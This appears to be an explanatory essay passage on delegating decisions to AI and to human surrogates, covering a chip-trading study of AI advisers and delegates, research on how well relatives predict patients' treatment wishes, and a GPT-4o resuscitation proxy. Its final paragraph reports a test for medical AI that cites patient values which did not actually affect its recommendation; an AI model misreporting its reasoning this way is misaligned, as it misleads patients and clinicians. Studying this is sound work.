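In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so trades could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same underlying AI. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. A coach commented on a move that the player drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could decline the help on any turn.

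| Kind of help | Share who would choose it for another game | Change in the group's gains |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |
| None | 21% | |

The last column compares each kind of help with groups that had no AI, which achieved 0.537 of the largest possible gain. The delegate raised this to about 0.62, but the evidence for the increase is only suggestive. The p-value was 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for three comparisons. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so they could have differed from the new groups in other ways.

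Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. Players changed 29% of the offers the adviser suggested, more often lowering than raising them. Only 31% changed their own offer after hearing from the coach, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time.

The filter does not fully account for the results. Accepted offers made with the adviser's help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, almost as much as the delegate's 3.29. The larger difference was in offers that players made without help, which produced 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games. The delegate's generous offers may have encouraged everyone to trade better, or the players who chose not to use the delegate may have been better traders. Time pressure could also have mattered, because players had 60 seconds for each turn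 and the AI used more than ten of them, which left less time to consider the adviser's suggestion.

Many players who preferred the adviser wanted control. One liked its help but added, "I still have full control". Nobody had told the players that the AI traded better than people did, so their caution was reasonable.

The game was also unusually favourable to delegation, because the researchers set each chip's value to each player, so nobody had to work out what a player wanted. Working that out was the hard part for Fell's agents, so their owners would have had more to gain from a veto, especially over car charging.

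### How well relatives know a patient's wishes

When a patient is in a coma and left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates, mostly relatives, tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than the next of kin.

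Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than the others, which would explain why both figures are above 68%. As with the lottery agents, much of the surrogates' apparent knowledge of the patient could have been knowledge of people in general.

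A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a stroke scenario in which 96% of 200 patient-surrogate pairs agreed on whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 patients wanted it and 195 surrogates predicted that their patient would, so answers paired at random would have agreed 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95.1% of the time. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was therefore only about 0.18. Across all four scenarios, 76.5% of answers agreed, but in the worst one kappa was slightly below zero.

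Evidence is mixed on whether talking about treatment beforehand helps surrogates predict patients' preferences. The review of 16 studies found no benefit. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which gives a median agreement of 71% across studies, includes two smaller studies that did find a benefit. In one, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher.

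Relatives tend to be confident that they know a person's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over what their partner wanted at the end of life and how well they knew these wishes, then compared their answers with the partner's own. More than 80% thought they knew the wishes rather well or very well, but between 35% and 81% answered correctly, depending on the question. Forty-two percent were wrong about whether their partner considered it important or unimportant to choose where to die.

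Their confidence did predict their accuracy to some extent. On three questions about medical treatment, people who thought they knew their partner's wishes "very well" got 0.52 more right than those who admitted knowing little, and those who answered "rather well" got 0.43 more right. A doctor could therefore learn something from a partner's admission of knowing little, but would learn little more from hearing "very well" instead of "rather well". Part of the gap between those who admitted knowing little and the other two groups may come from the "no idea" option on these questions, which earned no points and would have appealed most to people who were unsure.

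These people were judging their own knowledge of someone else, whereas Fell's participants were judging an agent's knowledge of them. A patient might spot her husband's mistakes about her preferences more easily than he could, but she may be unable to correct them by the time his answers matter.

Some researchers have proposed software that predicts a patient's wishes from the preferences of similar people. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made treatment decisions for someone else, of whom 21 supported the idea. But like the players who preferred the adviser, they wanted to keep the decision, and they thought surrogates should decide how to use the predictions. Some feared that hospitals might use the predictions to deny expensive care.

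### An AI proxy for resuscitation

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 15 people each trained an AI agent, based on GPT-4o, to decide whether they should receive resuscitation. All were aged 40 or over, and most had some experience of life-limiting illness, their own or that of someone close to them. Six could not name anyone they would trust with such a decision.

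Participants told the agent which daily activities mattered to them, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live while relatives disagreed about what to do. For each, they made their own decision, read the agent's recommendation and the reasons for it, and then said whether they agreed.

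People agreed with the agent in 65 of the 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen. Before anyone read the agent's reasons, its recommendation matched the person's decision in only 56 cases (75%).

| | Cases out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Agent matched the person's first decision | 56 |
| Agent contradicted it, and the person then agreed with the agent | 9 |
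| Agent contradicted it, and the person still disagreed | 10 |

Even a 75% match is weak evidence that the agent knew each person well. Most participants wanted resuscitation for the treatable infection, and most refused it when they had only weeks to live. Giving everyone the most popular answer in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 decisions, three fewer than the agent. This comparison puts the agent at a slight disadvantage, because the most popular answers are known only after participants have decided. A current model might also do better than GPT-4o.

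In the nine cases where people came to agree with the agent, its reasons may have reminded them of something important. They may also have deferred to a confident explanation. Asking them the same question again a few weeks later, without showing them the agent's answer, would help distinguish a considered change of mind from momentary agreement.

An AI's reasons can also mention a patient's values that had no effect on its recommendation. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) sets out a preference-change test that could detect this in medical AI. It gives four language models the same patient's case with different statements of what the patient wants, such as fewer side effects over a longer life, and once with no stated preference. Each model recommends a treatment, scores how aggressive it is from 1 to 5, and reports whether the patient's values influenced the recommendation. If the treatment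 and score stay the same whatever the patient wants, the values did not influence the recommendation, even if the model reports that they did.
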